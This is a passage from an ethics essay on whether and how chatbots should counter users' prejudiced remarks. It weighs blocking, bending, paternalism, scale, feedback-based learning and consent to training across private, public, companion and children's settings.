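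That is a particular problem when the prejudice is an unstated assumption. Suppose a landlord asks, "How can I spot applicants who'll wreck the place, so I don't end up with another immigrant?" A list of screening tips would leave the assumption about immigrants unchallenged. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, explain that unless somebody objects, such assumptions normally join the "common ground", the set of things everyone in a conversation takes for granted. It then becomes easier to make further remarks that rely on the assumption.

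Rae Langton calls the remedy "blocking". The listener states the hidden assumption and usually denies it. Caponetto and Cepollaro think a question can be enough, such as "Are you assuming that immigrants damage flats more than other tenants do?" The landlord can still defend the claim but must now do so openly. Blocking may have an extra benefit with a language model. The landlord's words stay in the context and can influence later replies, and an explicit objection could counter that influence.

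Caponetto and Cepollaro also describe a gentler method, "bending", in which the listener pretends to have understood something harmless. A chatbot could treat the landlord's question as a request for general advice on finding careful tenants. People have good reason to do this when open disagreement would be dangerous, but a chatbot faces no such danger. Bending is also mildly deceptive. Miller and colleagues hold that software should not deceive people unless its developers can justify the particular deception, and sparing a landlord some embarrassment seems a weak justification.

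### Targets of prejudice, and a speaker that may have no beliefs

Hate speech can make its targets doubt that others regard them as equals. Lepoutre's *Hate Speech in Public Discourse* accepts that public hate speech attacks people's dignity, but argues that counterspeech is a better way to block that harm than a ban. If the aim is to protect dignity, objecting to a hateful remark can succeed by reassuring its targets, even if the speaker learns nothing.

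Leaving the targets to object for themselves seems unfair. Cepollaro and colleagues point out that targets would have to attend more closely to speech that hurts them and then work to answer it. Their paper describes several views about who should take on this burden instead, including everyone who safely can, the state, and people with unusual influence. A chatbot could do some of the work without suffering from it. But the value of reassurance depends on who gives it. A private citizen may lack the authority to assure a minority of its equal standing, and a machine may have even less. Participants in the Civilbot experiment found its expressions of support hollow.

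It is unclear whether any of these reasons apply to a chatbot, which may hold no beliefs. Cepollaro and colleagues define counterspeech by the speaker's intention to prevent harm. If a chatbot has no intentions, its objection is at best what they call "accidental counterspeech", unless the company's intention is the one that counts. It seems right to consider the company's intention, because the company designed the chatbot to respond this way, profits from the conversation, and can often prevent harm with little effort.

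The reasons that depend on consequences therefore carry over best to chatbots. A false belief about immigrants does the same damage whether a person or a chatbot leaves it uncorrected, and a correction can be accurate even if the chatbot has no beliefs. The argument from silence carries over in part, because something without beliefs can't assent, but users may still take its silence as assent. Neff and Nagy recall that people told their secrets to Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, even after its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, explained how it worked. Solidarity carries over worst, because its value lies largely in someone choosing to take a side.

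### The case against objecting

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. A landlord who asks a chatbot for a tenancy agreement has not asked for moral improvement, and an adult might reasonably resent a product that offers it. The charge of paternalism is strongest against a chatbot meant to reform its users and weaker against one meant to protect the immigrants who will apply for the flat, since preventing harm to others isn't paternalism.

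Defenders of countering prejudice can also reply that every design influences the user. A chatbot that agrees with a prejudice makes it seem reasonable, and one that ignores it may do so too, though less strongly. Raicu (2022) raises a similar point about social media in *Learning from Tay's Encounter with Social Media*, asking whether a platform designed to encourage virtue would be paternalistic or just the flip side of the paternalism already in such products.

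A company can't avoid influencing its users, but that doesn't make every kind of influence equally acceptable. It may justify a one-sentence correction, which the landlord can dispute. Refusing to write the tenancy agreement until the landlord recants isn't justified on the same grounds, because it would use the landlord's need for help as leverage.

Scale makes it harder to defend the legitimacy of a chatbot correcting its users. A person who objects at dinner is one voice among several, whereas a popular assistant can make the same judgement in millions of private conversations. Lackey's principle is that power increases the duty to object, but a company's power is also the reason to worry when it objects. Nobody elected the company, and its users may live under different laws and customs.

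A company can reduce this problem by objecting on narrow grounds. "Where someone was born doesn't tell you how they'll treat a flat" assumes much less of a worldview than a verdict on immigration policy. Publishing the rules, as some companies do, also helps, and so would a way to appeal. Miller and colleagues praise Candid, a social media platform whose software scored posts and withheld the worst ones, and suggest letting people contest borderline decisions so that developers could correct what the software had learned. A chatbot's users could likewise flag an objection as mistaken and have a person review it.

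Mistakes would be common even if the rules were good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 500 million weekly users, that 1% of them quote or joke about prejudice each week, and that the assistant wrongly objects to 2% of those people. It would rebuke 100,000 people a week by mistake. The arguments for a duty to object don't cover these cases, because the remarks did no harm that needs counteracting.

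Correcting users is especially problematic when they use reclaimed slurs. Cepollaro and colleagues classify reclaiming a slur as a form of counterspeech, since it rejects the insulting use of the word and offers a proud one instead. A chatbot designed for counterspeech therefore works against its own purpose when it objects to a gay user's reclaimed slur. Humour poses a similar problem, because a joke at a bigot's expense may relieve stigma better than a fact-check but often has to repeat the bigotry to work. Clarifying questions do less harm, although people who have to explain themselves repeatedly may find even those insulting.

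Users may also find an accurate objection condescending, as many did on Reddit. Foote and colleagues cite research suggesting that people confide in chatbots partly because they don't fear being judged. A chatbot that judges them could lose that advantage. The fault may lie in how the chatbot objects, and Aird notes in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly* that knowing one ought to object is of little use without knowing how to do it well. Until a company learns how to make its chatbot object well, it has a reason to make it object less often.

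### Whose voices a learning chatbot should follow

Learning from users is one way to keep a chatbot from reflecting only a single company's values. Users know their own communities' jokes, manners and forms of address, some of which designers don't know. A chatbot that never learns from users keeps the assumptions of its designers and of its original training data, which contains very little African American English, for example. On this argument, learning from users treats them with respect as well as improving the product.

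Learning from use is a poor form of democracy because people who talk more have more influence. Suppose that 900 users rate one reply a month each and 100 users rate 30 each. Those 100 users then supply 77% of the ratings. They may be enthusiasts, lonely people or hostile users, and having more spare time doesn't give them a better claim to shape the chatbot. People harmed by its replies may stop using it, and so lose all their influence when they have most to complain about.

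A cap on each person's influence would make this fairer, but it leaves the harder question of whether a developer may discount some people's views altogether. Discounting dishonest ratings seems easy to defend, since they don't express the rater's views anyway. It is harder to defend discounting the views of a landlord who sincerely thinks the chatbot's objections are unfair.

Developers can usefully distinguish between how a chatbot treats the person giving feedback and how it treats everybody else. The landlord is the best judge of whether a reply felt condescending, and the developer should take that complaint seriously. The landlord has a much weaker claim to decide whether the chatbot should agree with other people that immigrants wreck flats. Immigrants have more at stake in that decision, and most of them will never see the conversation. A developer could therefore use the landlord's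 rating to improve the tone of an objection, but not to decide whether the chatbot objects.

A thumbs down doesn't show which complaint the user had, so the developer would have to ask. To be fair, developers must also check whose feedback the system ignores, since people whose dialect it misclassifies as abuse will have no way of knowing that it has done so. Telling users that the system has ignored their feedback would let them challenge mistakes, but it would also help hostile users test what gets through.

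### Consent to training

Miller and colleagues argue that the Tay experiment should have used people who had opted in, as responsible research on human subjects does. A line in the terms of service is a weak substitute, as the Lee Luda case showed. For consent to training to be meaningful, developers would at least have to tell people that others might encounter what they wrote, and let them refuse without losing the service.

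Learning only from users who opt in may make a chatbot less representative. Communities with reason to distrust technology companies may stay out, so the chatbot would learn less about them, while hostile users have a strong incentive to join. Paying members of under-represented communities to contribute on clear terms would be a better remedy than using their messages without their consent.

Even when every user consents to a chatbot learning from them, the chatbot can affect people who haven't consented. Miller and colleagues discuss a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which does not learn as it drives. The Tesla driver had chosen to try an experimental technology, but the driver of the truck the car hit had not. Similarly, a user can agree to help train a chatbot but can't agree on behalf of the friend whose messages they paste into the chat, or of the strangers who will talk to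 the retrained version. Consent can make data collection fair to the users who give it, but the company still owes care to everybody else.

### How the setting changes the arguments

In a private chat with an adult, the case for reassuring the targets of prejudice is at its weakest, since usually none of them is listening, though the user may belong to the group and be repeating what others have said about it. Worries about paternalism and surveillance are stronger than in public. The argument from silence is also fairly strong, since nobody else can correct the claim. On balance, these reasons favour a short correction when the false claim affects what the user is about to do, and more restraint with passing remarks. They hardly apply to someone who is only baiting the chatbot. Lepoutre (2019) points out in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?* that many people who spread falsehoods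 don't believe them, and such a person has no false belief to correct.

Much of this reverses when the chatbot replies in public. Targets and undecided readers may be watching, which strengthens the arguments from dignity and silence, and a user who posts in public has less claim to be left alone. But other people may already have objected, which weakens the chatbot's duty to object, and Lackey warns that another rebuke can become callous when the speaker is already embarrassed. Repeating a stereotype to reject it may also make it more familiar to a large audience. Cepollaro and colleagues report evidence that people exaggerate the risk of this backfiring, though the evidence comes from experiments on fact-checking. Wrongly accusing someone of prejudice is worse in public because it can damage their reputation. A chatbot that has learned prejudice from its users also does the most harm in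 public, so the case for strict limits on learning is strongest there.

Almost all of these arguments apply more strongly to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or comfort. Lackey holds that close relationships can create duties to speak up, and silence from a friend looks more like agreement than silence from a search tool does. But the company manufactured the friendship, and a lonely user may experience an objection as rejection. The user's attachment gives the chatbot's objections more influence, but also makes that influence easier to abuse. Consent to training is also more doubtful, because people tell companions things about themselves and others that they would tell nobody else. A companion that learns only within one user's conversations avoids spreading those confidences, but it may drift towards that user's prejudices with no one else to correct it.

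The objection that correcting users is paternalistic is much weaker for children, since adults are supposed to guide them. It is still questionable whether a company has the right to do so, because guiding children is first the job of parents and teachers, who may disagree with the company. A child who says something prejudiced has often heard it from someone else and may not understand it, so a question and a simple explanation make more sense than blame. Children also can't give meaningful consent to training, and they may be less able than adults to doubt what a chatbot tells them. According to Stockholm University's summary of Langton's lectures, *Wedberg Lectures 2022* (2022), a speaker can gain authority just because listeners go along with it. A child may give a chatbot that kind of authority whether it is correcting a prejudice or repeating one it learned from other users, which is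 a strong reason not to let a children's chatbot learn from unreviewed conversations.
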